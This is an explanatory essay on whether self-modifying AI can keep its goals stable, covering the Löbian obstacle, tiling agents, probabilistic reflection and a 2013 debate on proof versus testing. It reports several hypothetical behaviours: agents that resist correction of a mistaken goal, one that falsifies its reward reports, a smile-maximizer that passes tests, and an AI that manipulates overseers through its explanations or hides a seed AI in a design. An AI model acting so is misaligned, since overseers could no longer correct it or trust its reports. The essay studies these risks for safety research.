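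People guide the search for the proof and a computer checks every step, because neither can do the whole job alone. A computer searching unaided would have too many possible steps to try, since their number grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Engineers can see which route is promising, but they cannot reliably check the finished proof. Someone who misjudged only one step in a million would misjudge about 10,000 steps in a proof of ten billion.

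Yudkowsky suggested that an AI modifying its own code might both invent large designs, as engineers do, and verify them as reliably as a proof checker. Its goals could then stay "knowably stable" through a great many rewrites. He did not claim that this was the only way to keep them stable.

The AI would need such reliability because even rare harmful changes accumulate over many rewrites.

The argument rests on several premises, which can fail separately:

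1. A machine-checked proof does not become less reliable as it gets longer. This is the best supported of them, provided that the checker itself is correct.
2. An AI that can invent a design can also find a proof about it. Chip engineers plan their designs with verification in mind, and Necula's programmers could add a test wherever a proof was hard to find. An AI could likewise avoid designs that it cannot prove correct, at the price of passing over some good ones.
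3. Someone can state "keeps the same goals" precisely enough to prove it, which is much harder than specifying a chip.
4. The processor follows its instructions so predictably that a proof about the code also holds for the running program.
5. Each new version will demand the same standard of proof before the next rewrite, and its predecessor can establish that it will.

Yudkowsky addressed the third premise by seeking guarantees about an agent's aims rather than its results. Nobody could have proved from the code of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat world champion Garry Kasparov, but someone who inspected the code could find that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. Guaranteeing only the aim makes the specification smaller, because it no longer has to describe the outside world. It still has to define the aim, and "a winning position in chess" is far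 easier to define than most things people want from an AI.

If the premises hold, the AI needs to understand the new code at least well enough to find the proof, but people do not need to be able to read it. Finding a program by trial and error would not help the AI prove anything about it.

### Why an agent would want to keep its goal

Yudkowsky's argument concerns whether an AI could preserve its goals, not whether it would try to. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try. As Everitt and colleagues summarise his argument, a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions also work towards it, so an agent that replaced its goal would be working against its current one. On his website, Omohundro lists goal preservation among the "drives" of rational systems, along with self-improvement, self-protection and the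 acquisition of resources. An agent with drives for both self-improvement and goal preservation would want to rewrite itself without changing its goal.

Everitt and colleagues found that this depends on how the agent evaluates its options. They compare three kinds of agent that can change their utility function at any step. A hedonistic agent scores each future event by the utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent scores the future by its current function, but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions no matter what it changes. A realistic agent also uses its current function, but predicts that the policy it is about to install will choose its actions.

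The chess-playing agent that could replace its utility function with the constant 1 shows the difference. Suppose it scores an average of 0.5 per move under its original function and values each move at 0.9 times the one before. If it keeps that function, its play is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + …, which adds up to 5. After the replacement, it would rate every move equally, so it would play carelessly and score, say, 0.1 per move by the original function. It can still choose a good move at the moment of switching.

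| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 on every move, for the highest possible total of 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well whether or not it rewrites itself, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent expects 0.5 for the present move and 0.1 for each of the nine later ones, for a total of 0.5 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.4.

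Everitt and colleagues prove the general result for the realistic agent one step at a time. Suppose the agent's current policy chooses the best actions by the original utility function, and the agent considers installing a policy that would choose worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation some probability, so installing the worse policy would lower its expected utility, and an optimal policy would not install it. The next policy is therefore as good as the current one, and so is the one after that. The agent can still change itself in harmless ways, for example by running faster. The new policy may also behave badly in situations that the agent's own choices never lead to.

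The Gödel machine evaluates rewrites in the realistic way. Schmidhuber uses the same reasoning to argue that it would not adopt a bogus utility function, since it would first have to prove that the new function was better according to the old one. Neither result protects the utility function's input. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess agent might alter the chessboard program so that it reports high rewards for games the agent has not won.

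Goal stability is also a problem when the goal is wrong. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning.

### Wanting to keep a goal and being able to check

Even a realistic agent may put its goal at risk. Suppose it can move to faster hardware that would make it 10 per cent more successful, but with a 1 per cent chance of corrupting its utility function so badly that it achieves nothing more. Moving is worth 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089 times as much as staying, so the agent moves. If it takes the same risk a hundred times, the chance that its goal remains uncorrupted is about 37 per cent.

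A Gödel machine with the standard utility function would also make the move, once it had proved that this calculation was right and that no better option was coming. The theorem it must prove compares average utility and does not require the goal to survive. A designer could make the machine refuse by using Schmidhuber's worst-case utility function, but it would then also refuse many good changes that carried a small risk.

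The agent in this example knows the odds. Everitt and colleagues assume throughout that an agent knows what each self-modification will do to it, and they call removing this assumption an important next step. Without the assumption, an agent with good reason to keep its goal may still install code that changes that goal, because it has misjudged what the code does. The Gödel machine would guard against this by requiring a proof, but only for changes whose effects it can derive from its axioms.

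## 2013 to 2025: why an AI has trouble proving that its successor is safe

If a Gödel machine rewrites itself but keeps its proof searcher, the new program can make further rewrites. The machine must then show that the proofs its successor will act on are reliable, although nobody has found them yet. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff isolated this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

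The title compares a line of successors to identical tiles covering a floor. An agent tiles if it will approve a successor with the same goal and the same way of making decisions, which will approve another of the same kind, and so on. In the reference entry *Tiling Agents*, the question is how the first agent can trust that all the later agents will keep goals similar to its own.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model leaves out most of what makes an agent intelligent. Its agent follows a single rule, which is to act only when it has proved that the action meets its goal.

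### An agent that acts only on proof

Suppose an agent controls the valves of a reservoir, and its goal is that the reservoir does not overflow this season. It can choose a valve setting itself, or it can build a faster successor and let the successor choose. The argument needs five symbols:

- T is the agent's theory, meaning its axioms and rules of inference. It includes arithmetic and whatever the agent knows about the river, the valves and its own code.
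- G is the statement that the reservoir does not overflow.
- b is the statement that the valves are put in one particular setting.
- b → G means "if b, then G", so it is the claim that this setting is safe.
- □P means "there is a proof of P in T", where P can be any statement.

A proof is a finite text that a program can check, and arithmetic can represent texts as numbers. T can therefore express □P, even though □P is a claim about T itself.

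The agent chooses a setting only after finding a proof in T of b → G, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same theory. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that the reservoir will be safe in the successor's hands. It would like to argue as follows, for every setting b:

1. If the successor chooses b, then □(b → G).
2. If □(b → G), then b → G.
3. Therefore, if the successor chooses b, then G.

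The agent can get line 1 by reading the successor's code, which shows that the successor never acts without a proof. Line 3 follows from the other two. The agent also needs to prove line 2 in T, but line 2 can't generally be proved there. This is so even though line 2 looks like the safest of the three, since it is only the claim that when T proves a setting safe, the setting is safe.

### Löb's theorem

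In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system T can prove □P → P, meaning "if T can prove P, then P is true," then T can already prove P. T can therefore prove that it is reliable about a statement only if it can also prove the statement itself.

The proof uses three facts about any theory T that contains enough arithmetic. First, if T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable in T. Second, T proves that if P → Q and P are both provable in T, so is Q. Third, T proves the first fact about itself, in symbols □P → □□P.

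The proof also needs a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof in T, then P". L can refer to itself through the same kind of construction that let Moser and colleagues' program run the checker on its own code.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □P → P | The assumption |
| 2 | L ↔ (□L → P) | The construction of L |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | By line 2, a proof of L can be turned into a proof of □L → P |
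| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Proofs combine |
| 5 | □L → □□L | If L has a proof, T can prove that it has one |
| 6 | □L → □P | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → P | Lines 6 and 1 |
| 8 | L | Lines 2 and 7 |
| 9 | □L | T has just proved L |
| 10 | P | Lines 7 and 9 |

Line 2 of the agent's argument has the form □P → P, with b → G in place of P. By Löb's theorem, T can prove line 2 for a given setting only if T can already prove that the setting is safe. The agent therefore gains nothing from its successor demanding proofs. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* describes the result as an agent that cannot trust later proofs without essentially redoing them all from scratch.

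The problem is clearest for a dangerous setting, such as closing every outlet when T can prove that this would make the reservoir overflow. Line 2 then amounts to the claim that T will never prove that closing every outlet is safe. This claim is true if T is free of contradictions. But T can prove the claim only if T also proves that closing every outlet is safe, which would make T contradict itself. The agent can therefore prove that the setting is dangerous, but may be unable to prove that its successor will never find a faulty proof that the setting is safe.

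Adding □P → P to T as an axiom for every P makes things worse. When P is 0 = 1, Löb's theorem gives a proof of P, and a theory that proves a contradiction proves every statement, including that every valve setting is safe.

### The code can be perfectly readable

The successor in this argument could be an exact copy of the agent, written in ten lines that any programmer could follow. The agent could read those lines and correctly conclude that its successor acts only on proof. But it would still lack a proof that T is reliable, and studying the code further would not provide one. The Löbian obstacle therefore does not depend on the code being strange or opaque.

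The obstacle also does not affect many useful rewrites. To prove that a faster routine "chooses as before", the agent does not have to show that any choice is good, so it does not need line 2. The same is true of proving a compiler correct. The obstacle appears when the agent has to show that a successor's new choices will meet the goal.

An agent can run into this problem without building a successor. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a later post, points out that an agent has the same problem when it reasons about its own future behaviour, since its later self will also act on proofs it has yet to find. *Embedded Agency* makes the general point that such an agent has to treat itself as one more physical system, whose parts can be modified and can work against one another. If somebody offers the agent ten dollars to shut itself down for good, and it counts only gains it can prove, it may accept,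 because the ten dollars are certain and it can prove nothing in general about the value of its later choices.

### Why the agent cannot check each choice in advance

The agent could avoid line 2 by working out which setting the successor will choose and proving that setting safe. This is easy when the successor has two settings to choose from. But an agent usually builds a successor to find good actions that the agent itself would miss.

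In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI wanted an agent to reason reliably about its future versions, even when those versions are far more intelligent than the agent. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that an author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would do. Similarly, someone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play just as well as the champion.

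The agent therefore has to reason about its successor in general terms. According to the reference entry *Vingean reflection*, the theory of tiling agents requires an agent to mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, phrases such as "for every action". The agent may reason that the successor will have a proof for every setting it chooses, but not that the successor will open the fourth outlet on Tuesday. The entry suggests that an agent reasons the same way when it considers whether to think for another minute. A chess player can expect a better move from the extra minute without knowing which move it will be, since a player who already knew the move would not need to think.

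A long line of successors makes the detailed method impossible even in principle. In a discussion of the obstacle, Fallenstein imagined a first system, AI_1, that builds AI_2, which builds AI_3, and so on up to AI_1,000,000. If AI_1,000,000 does harm, AI_1's goal fails, so AI_1 should take it into account before building anything. But AI_1 can't inspect AI_1,000,000's code, because nobody has written it. It knows only the rule by which each generation builds the next:

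1. AI_999,999 built AI_1,000,000 only after proving that AI_1,000,000 was safe.
2. Whatever AI_999,999 proves is true.
3. Therefore AI_1,000,000 is safe.

The same reasoning would cover every generation in between, and it would stay short no matter how many generations there were. It depends entirely on the second step, which is again □P → P.

Fallenstein offered this picture to correct a misunderstanding of the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle blocks the general argument for the whole line, even if every change in it is safe and has a proof. Critics took the complaint to be that a system that insists on proof will miss safe changes that have no proof. That is also true, and Schmidhuber accepted it for the Gödel machine, but it is less serious because an agent can miss some good changes and still improve.

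### Trust that runs out

An agent can vouch for a theory weaker than its own. Start with an ordinary theory T0, consisting of arithmetic and some facts about the reservoir, and build three stronger ones:

- T1 is T0 plus the axiom "if T0 proves P, then P" for every statement P.
- T2 is T1 plus the axiom "if T1 proves P, then P" for every P.
- T3 is T2 plus the axiom "if T2 proves P, then P" for every P.

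Löb's theorem doesn't rule out any of these axioms, because each is about a theory lower than the one that contains it. If T0 proves only true statements, so do the other theories.

Suppose the first agent uses T3 and builds a successor that uses T2. From the successor's code, the agent concludes that the successor will choose a valve setting only if T2 proves the setting safe. T3 has an axiom that whatever T2 proves is true. So any setting the successor chooses will be safe, and the agent can approve the successor without knowing which setting it will choose. The successor can approve an agent that uses T1 in the same way, and that agent can approve one that uses T0.

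The chain ends at T0 because an agent with T0 has no axiom that would let it trust a successor's proofs, though it can still choose a setting that it proves safe for itself. Starting with T1,000,000 allows a million generations instead of three, but the number must be chosen in advance. If the agent uses up one level each time it relies on its own later reasoning, and does so once a second, a million levels last less than twelve days.

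Each successor also has a weaker theory than its maker, although its maker wanted it to be better at everything. The difference between T1,000,000 and T999,999 would hardly matter for most practical questions, since they differ only in what they can prove in rather unusual cases. But this kind of trust makes the decline unavoidable. If one theory can prove that everything another theory proves is true, it can prove all the other's theorems and also that the other is free of contradictions, which the other cannot prove.

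An agent that required only freedom from contradiction would have more choice. In 1936 the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved ordinary arithmetic free of contradictions in a system that is neither stronger nor weaker than arithmetic. But freedom from contradiction is not enough for the reservoir, because a theory can be free of contradictions and still prove false statements.

Another partial remedy limits the length of proofs. For any fixed number k, T can prove "if P has a proof of at most k symbols, then P". If such a proof exists, T proves P. If none exists, T can confirm that by checking every text of up to k symbols. This exhaustive search is infeasible, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 texts of length 100. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* also notes that bounded proofs fail when deep reasoning is needed. A successor that needs a proof longer than k symbols has no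 approval to act on it.

### Keeping the same theory

Fallenstein found a way to avoid the decline, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff include in their paper under the name parametric polymorphism. It keeps one theory for every generation but makes each agent's claims slightly more modest. The theory contains a symbol κ (kappa), which stands for a whole number that no axiom fixes. In place of "whatever I prove is true", it has this axiom for every statement about κ:

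If κ > 0 and this theory proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1).

For the reservoir, let P(κ) be "there is no overflow in the next κ days". Each agent acts only if it can prove that its action makes P(κ) true. Today's agent considers handing control to a successor tomorrow, with the same theory and the same rule. The successor will act only if it can prove that there will be no overflow in the κ days after the handover. By the axiom, today's agent can conclude that there will be none in the κ − 1 days after the handover. If it can also prove that there will be no overflow today, it has covered the required κ days. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. So it approves the successor, which can approve another in the same way, and so on indefinitely.

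The axiom is harmless because it is trivially true when κ is 0, and its truth for each larger number depends only on its truth for the number below. The reservoir's managers, who are outside the theory, can replace κ with any number.

The method suits goals of avoiding something. Suppose the agent must instead ensure that somebody inspects the dam, so that P(κ) becomes "somebody inspects the dam within κ days". When κ is 0, the inspection has to happen today, so the agent can't leave it to a successor, even one that would do a better job.

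Löb's theorem rules out a kind of self-trust that would really go wrong. Yudkowsky described the danger in 2013 as the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent trusts its successors completely and puts off the inspection whenever it can prove that one will take place later. It reasons that tomorrow's agent will either inspect the dam or have a proof that somebody will do so later. It trusts that whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true, so it concludes that the dam will be inspected either way and does nothing today. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever inspects the dam.

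A designer could also leave T alone and build the trust into the agent's decision rule. The agent might take any action that T proves safe, and build any successor that follows the same rule. If T proves only true statements, no agent in this line of successors will ever flood the reservoir. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* starts from a related idea. Defending it in discussion, its author accepted the theorems but disputed their relevance. The author argued that an agent that acts on T's proofs already behaves as if T were reliable, so it should be able to treat a successor's proofs the same way without first proving that they are true.

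This is a reasonable account of what engineers do when they trust a proof checker. But self-modification cannot improve the fixed rule. The agent may rewrite everything else, but if it finds a better way of reasoning than T, it has no grounds for approving a successor that reasons that way. Lenat accepted a similar limit when he stopped Eurisko's heuristics from editing a small layer of its code. Some researchers would accept a fixed outer layer in a powerful AI, as long as everything inside it could still become very capable. Whether that is enough depends on how far the AI is meant to improve itself.

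### Replacing proof with probability

Löb's theorem concerns what a theory can prove, so it does not directly apply to an agent that is 99 per cent sure, but has not proved, that its successor's conclusions are true. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, made this point in 2013. The impossibility proof therefore does not rule out such an agent, but somebody still has to show that an agent can reason sensibly about its own probabilities.

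Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013) did part of this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They wanted a system that gives every statement a probability and has correct beliefs about those probabilities. Their condition was that whenever the probability of P lies strictly between two numbers a and b, the system is certain that it does. They proved that probabilities meeting this condition exist. The work came out of a MIRI workshop in November 2012, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

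The condition mentions a range because the earlier problem would return if the system knew its own probabilities exactly. Let S be the sentence "the probability of S is less than 1", and suppose that the system gives S a probability of 0.7. Then the system is certain that the probability of S lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and so is certain that it is less than 1. But that is S itself, so the system should have given S a probability of 1. The same argument excludes every other value below 1. The system must therefore give S a probability of exactly 1, while being certain that this probability is less than 1 but greater than 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. Its belief about this probability is wrong, but the error is smaller than any positive real number.

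A reasoner can apparently tolerate an error that small, whereas no consistent theory could contain the corresponding exact statement. But the result does not provide an agent. The researchers also looked for a system that, on learning that its probability for a statement lies between a and b, would keep that probability roughly in that range. By 2013 they had an algorithm that did this with the help of a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. They could not find a system that both had this property and was certain that it did. Critics also asked how the probabilities were supposed to represent an AI and its successor.

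Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues described in *Logical Induction* (2016), came closer to something a machine might do. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* counts the method among the ways round the obstacle because it drops the assumption that a statement is simply proved or not proved. It resembles a betting market in mathematical statements. Each day, the system sets a price between 0 and 1 for each statement. At a price of 0.8, a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true costs 80 cents. The traders are all the programs that can work out their bets reasonably fast. The system has to set its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

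This condition forces the prices to become sensible long before any proofs arrive. If the system has no time to compute some distant digit of π, it will eventually price each of the ten possibilities at about 0.1, because traders could otherwise exploit it. For the same reason, it comes to trust its future prices. In cases where its price for a statement will later be above 0.8, it already expects the statement to be true at least about 80 per cent of the time. This is a probabilistic version of □P → P that the system can hold about itself without contradiction.

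However, the guarantee applies only in the long run, with no limit on how long the prices take to become good. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is also far too slow to use. It forms beliefs but doesn't choose actions, and the trust it develops is in its own later prices. An agent would need a further argument to justify replacing itself with a program of a different design.

### Trust between agents that maximise expected utility

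In the conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky said that he did not favour formal systems in their existing form, because logic is poorly suited to an uncertain environment. He wanted an AI to reason about the world with probabilities and to prove things about that reasoning. The proofs were meant to keep each self-modification from adding an independent chance of error.

An agent of this kind needs a probabilistic reason to hand over its decisions. Suppose it has to choose between two plans and expects each to be worth 5. It knows that its successor will study them further and estimate one at 8 and the other at 2, but it doesn't know which will be which. If the agent trusts those estimates, it expects 8 from handing over, since the successor will pick the plan it rates higher. If it thinks the estimates are no better than noise, it expects 5, the same as from choosing for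 itself. If it thinks they are reversed, it expects only 2.

To trust its successor in the way required here, the agent must expect a plan to be worth x on average across all the cases in which the successor values that plan at x. The successor can be wrong in particular cases as long as its errors cancel out. If the agent has this trust in the successor's estimates for every available plan, and the successor shares its utility function, the agent will never expect handing over the decision to be worse than choosing now.

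Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoners, but note that he did not show that such reasoners tile. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy based on its initial expectations and keeps to it, instead of reconsidering after each new observation.

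A standard puzzle shows why this matters for self-modification. A perfectly accurate predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, she gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 4,950 dollars (half of 10,000 minus half of 100). Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses 100 dollars, so an agent that reconsiders at that point will refuse.

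An ordinary agent that expects this has a reason, before the toss, to rewrite itself into an agent that will pay. Its way of making decisions therefore doesn't tile, even though its goal never changes and it understands its own code completely. An updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself, because it judges the policy by its value before the toss and so would already pay.

Demski and colleagues ask when one agent would choose to leave another as it is, instead of whether a successor's reasoning is provably reliable. Their mathematical results are about idealised agents, so an engineer who wanted to use them would still have to show that a real program satisfied their conditions.

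### How much its discoverers claimed for it

In an online discussion of an early draft of the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky said that he did not expect the difficulty with Löb's theorem to block AI, and that he was not proposing his proof-bound agents as a design. He was rejecting a common reading of the paper, that the theorem would stop anyone from building a self-improving AI, or a safe one. Researchers had suspected for years that standard methods would fail when an agent reasoned about itself, and the paper turned one such failure into a precise problem they could start working on. Yudkowsky granted that solving it might not bring a safe AI closer.

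Some critics doubted that research should start with the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. They argued that evolution produced people who plan ahead, rely on their future selves and change their own habits without running into it, and that an AI built on other principles might not run into it either. Those who took the obstacle seriously replied that evolution never had to make planning very reliable. People's plans and values drift, and nobody has had to keep a goal intact through a million rewrites of their own brain.

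## 2013 to 2018: whether proof is needed or understanding and testing will do

The Löbian obstacle would matter less if an AI could keep its goals through many rewrites without proofs. On 27 October 2013, five people argued about whether proof was needed, in the conversation that Open Philanthropy published. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called the meeting because he, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei thought MIRI had a bad strategy. Steinhardt was then a graduate student, and Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, defended the strategy.

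Yudkowsky knew of no technique that would turn a powerful AI made of arbitrary parts into a safe one, so he wanted developers to design for safety from the start. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later in development it could be added.

### Which parts may be opaque

Amodei began with systems that recognise images. People can't follow in detail how such a system classifies what it sees, but he doubted that this would make an AI that contained one as a module dangerous. The AI might misperceive something and act on the mistake, but he thought it very likely that the AI could understand the module and its limitations, even if people couldn't read it, and could build others like it.

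Amodei asked Yudkowsky to imagine that Google sold a vision system about as good as human sight. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put one into a safe AI if people understood the learning algorithm, the learned numbers stayed separate from that algorithm, and the system could only supply information, not make decisions. He was much more nervous about a "soup" of mutating programs that sometimes broke out of their sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted code.

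He was least worried about components whose output something else can check. If one part of an AI searches for proofs and another part checks them, it does not matter how the first part works, as long as it isn't a hostile superintelligence that can escape and destroy the rest. Similarly, Necula and Lee's kernel could safely run a packet filter from an untrusted programmer because it first checked a proof that the filter was safe.

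Yudkowsky worried most about components that choose actions directly, especially if nobody knows why they work. A developer might mutate policies at random, run them in simulation and keep whichever worked best over the last thousand runs. If such a policy also decided how the AI modified itself, he thought it might take another 50 years of research to get anything useful out of it.

Steinhardt replied that a system that blindly repeated what had worked before would not work well enough to be a threat. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are also just what worked the last several million times, and they function, though they break all the time. Steinhardt thought brains were sturdier, because hardly any decision depends on a single part. Yudkowsky pointed out that people cannot edit their own code.

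So the two sides disagreed about how much rigour to demand of the parts that control what the AI will become, and not really about opaque perception.

### Tests in one setting, use in another

Yudkowsky called each self-modification "a potentially critical failure". He contrasted self-modification with learning something new within a fixed set of algorithms, which limit the harm a mistake can do. A change to the code can remove those limits.

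Steinhardt suspected Yudkowsky of distrusting every kind of statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky said that he trusted such guarantees to cover exactly what they covered. After 1,000 draws from a well-mixed barrel without a failure, for example, he would believe that the next draw had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If every failure rate is equally likely at the outset, Laplace's rule gives the chance that the next draw fails after n successes as 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 1,002 here.

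Test results support a statistical prediction about the next case only if that case comes from the same distribution as the tests. When an AI has behaved well in 10,000 simulations and then acts once in the real world, that action comes from a different distribution. Yudkowsky expected an AI's rise to superintelligence to change many conditions that had stayed constant during every earlier test.

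He gave the example of an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by making people happy, so its programmers see 10,000 good results. Later it becomes able to produce smiling faces directly and covers everything with them. The test results were genuine, and the AI's goal never changed.

Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei thought it must have a very brittle model of the world. It would need to know a lot about what makes people happy to make them smile in the first place. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between happiness and smiles perfectly well. He said the programmers had misunderstood the AI, because they had only watched its behaviour and could not look inside.

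Steinhardt's better objection was that the world changes all the time, so an AI that could not cope with changes such as moved web addresses would fail long before it became superintelligent. Any AI that did become superintelligent would therefore have an architecture that handled new situations well.

That is a good reason to expect competence in new situations, but the AI in the example is competent. It adapts very well to its new powers and uses them to pursue the goal it always had. The problem is also worse for a self-modifying AI than for a fixed program, because each successful rewrite takes the AI further from the conditions in which anyone tested it.

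Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test other parts statistically and add spare hardware in case a cosmic ray damages something. Steinhardt objected that a Mars rover works in an unusually simple environment, because "there's not that much stuff" in space. He thought a more complicated setting was a reason to rely less on formal proof. Amodei summed up the disagreement as whether to respond to complexity by trying harder for formal guarantees or by thinking in more statistical terms.

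Yudkowsky doubted that statistical testing could give anyone even 90 per cent confidence in a superintelligence. His reason was that the system would operate in a different setting from the one it was tested in, and no number of tests beforehand can remove that difference. He had no calculation to support this doubt.

### False beliefs and altered values

Amodei suggested that safety and competence might go together. An AI trained in a virtual world, for example, might have basic misconceptions about the real one. If most potentially dangerous AIs had misconceptions like that, they would fail before they could do much harm. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI must be competent to be safe, but saw no reason why competence would be enough.

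He based this on a difference between beliefs and values. If a self-modification leaves an AI believing that things fall upwards, its predictions start to fail, and the healthy parts of the system can find the fault. If a cosmic ray makes it revise its beliefs in the wrong direction every time, it soon stops functioning. Yudkowsky described this as reality biting back. But if a faulty change alters a tenth of the AI's utility function, its predictions remain as accurate as before, and the unaltered nine-tenths gets no sign of the fault.

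Steinhardt considered an AI that works out its values from evidence, using a fixed rule from its designers called a meta-utility function. Its particular goals would then be conclusions like any others, so a fault that spoiled them might well spoil other conclusions too, and the AI would notice. As an early example, he described systems that watch an expert drive and infer how much the driver cares about a smooth surface or good grip.

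Yudkowsky pointed out that in such systems the programmers have already supplied the categories. An AI that forms its own has a reason to get some of them right, because wrong ones lead to failed predictions. For example, it will need to predict what people approve of. But the concept that best predicts approval includes every way of fooling people into it, and separating those from what people really want wouldn't make the AI's predictions more accurate. Steinhardt granted that facts about the world can't by themselves tell an AI what to value. Somebody has to tie its values to something the world gives feedback on.

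Yudkowsky guessed that 10 per cent of the work would be finding the right rule and 90 per cent would be building the rest of the AI so that it kept following that rule as it improved itself.

The difference he described is real, but engineers can reduce it by storing a copy of the utility function outside the AI and comparing the two after every change. The comparison would reveal even a single altered bit, without anyone having to understand the function. But it detects only changes to the text. If the function refers to "people" and a rewrite changes what the AI counts as a person, the two copies will still match even though the goal has changed.

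### Explanations that the AI supplies

If people could look inside the AI, they might notice such a change. Karnofsky had proposed an AI that would work rather like Google Maps, suggesting a plan, showing its reasons and leaving the decision to people. Developers could also test it long before anyone had to trust it to do more.

Yudkowsky imagined asking such an AI to design a protein-making facility that could cure malaria. The design includes the seed of a small, separate AI, because that is an effective way to cure malaria. The seed isn't hidden, but it is labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator", and the full explanation is too hard for people to follow. They build the facility anyway because they want to cure malaria.

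Amodei thought that good tools for displaying the AI's internal state would catch this, because a protein factory and an independent AI are very different. The AI would predict very different futures with and without the extra component, and people could compare the two predictions. Yudkowsky agreed that this might work, unless somebody had limited the AI to looking one year ahead, thinking that would make it safer.

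He worried mainly that every explanation would have to come from the AI itself. Suppose someone picks one of the AI's millions of current goals at random and finds gibberish. They ask for a translation and get five pages, because the AI first has to explain its concepts. The AI chooses what goes in those pages, so if it has goals of its own, it can choose whatever serves them. Amodei suggested wiping the AI's memory between questions to limit manipulation. Yudkowsky replied that whatever had led it to manipulate people the first time would lead it to do so again.

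They tried the argument on an extreme case in which the AI predicts that machines will consume the Earth within 20 years, whether or not people shut it down. Amodei said he would shut it down anyway, and that people would need very high confidence in the AI's concepts, values and honesty to leave it running. He came close to conceding Yudkowsky's point about explanations that nobody can check independently.

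Other explanations need less trust. People can wait and measure a river level the AI has predicted, or run a proof checker on its proof. The difficulty is greatest for claims about distant consequences or the AI's own aims, where its own statements may be the only evidence.

Amodei's original argument does not solve this problem, because even if an AI completely understands its opaque vision module, people still have only the AI's report that a change is safe.

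Both sides agreed that a lot depended on transparency. Yudkowsky said that if making a safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he expected, and Amodei called this the linchpin of their debate. Steinhardt said that Deep Blue was far from transparent, yet everybody trusted it not to build an army of tiny robots. Yudkowsky thought this was because Deep Blue was weak and modelled nothing beyond the chessboard. Amodei doubted that it was so opaque, since someone could look through the moves it was considering and summarise them.

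They also disagreed about what developers would do. Yudkowsky thought that researchers looked for something that worked, then tried to understand it, and used it even if they could not. For example, a single decision tree, which classifies cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, is easy to read, but researchers get better results by combining many trees, which are much harder to follow together. Steinhardt replied that getting a system to work and understanding it go together, because people have to understand a system well enough to debug it. The need to debug does push developers towards readable systems, but only until the system performs well.

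### Changes chosen because they are easy to check

In an online discussion from the same period, Steinhardt argued that an AI could avoid much of the difficulty by being selective about its changes. He described a program that runs in a loop. A function called chooseAction picks an action, the program updates its record of the world, and another function calculates the utility. Now the AI wants to replace chooseAction with a new function, chooseAction2. One possible specification is that the new program eventually does better and stays better:

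There is a number N such that for every n > N, utility2(n) > utility(n).

Here n is the number of steps, and utility2 is the program's utility with the new function. No method can decide this for every possible chooseAction2, for reasons like those behind Rice's theorem. But the AI writes chooseAction2 itself, so it can choose a version that is easy to reason about.

Steinhardt gave the example of dividing the states of the world into a finite number of groups. The checker draws an arrow from one group to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second. It then has to examine only the arrows, and questions about a finite set of arrows are decidable.

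In one version of the reservoir example from the discussion of the Löbian obstacle, the level can be anything from 0 to 100, and rain adds between 0 and 15 a day. A proposed new rule releases 20 on any day that starts with the level at 60 or above, and nothing on other days.

| Group | Level today | Level tomorrow | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to under 60 | 0 to under 75 | Low, medium |
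| Medium | 60 to under 80 | 40 to under 75 | Low, medium |

No arrow leads from these groups to a level of 80 or above, so the new rule will never let the reservoir overflow if it starts below 80. The checker established this for every possible sequence of rainy and dry days by examining two groups, without using any information about how the AI found the rule.

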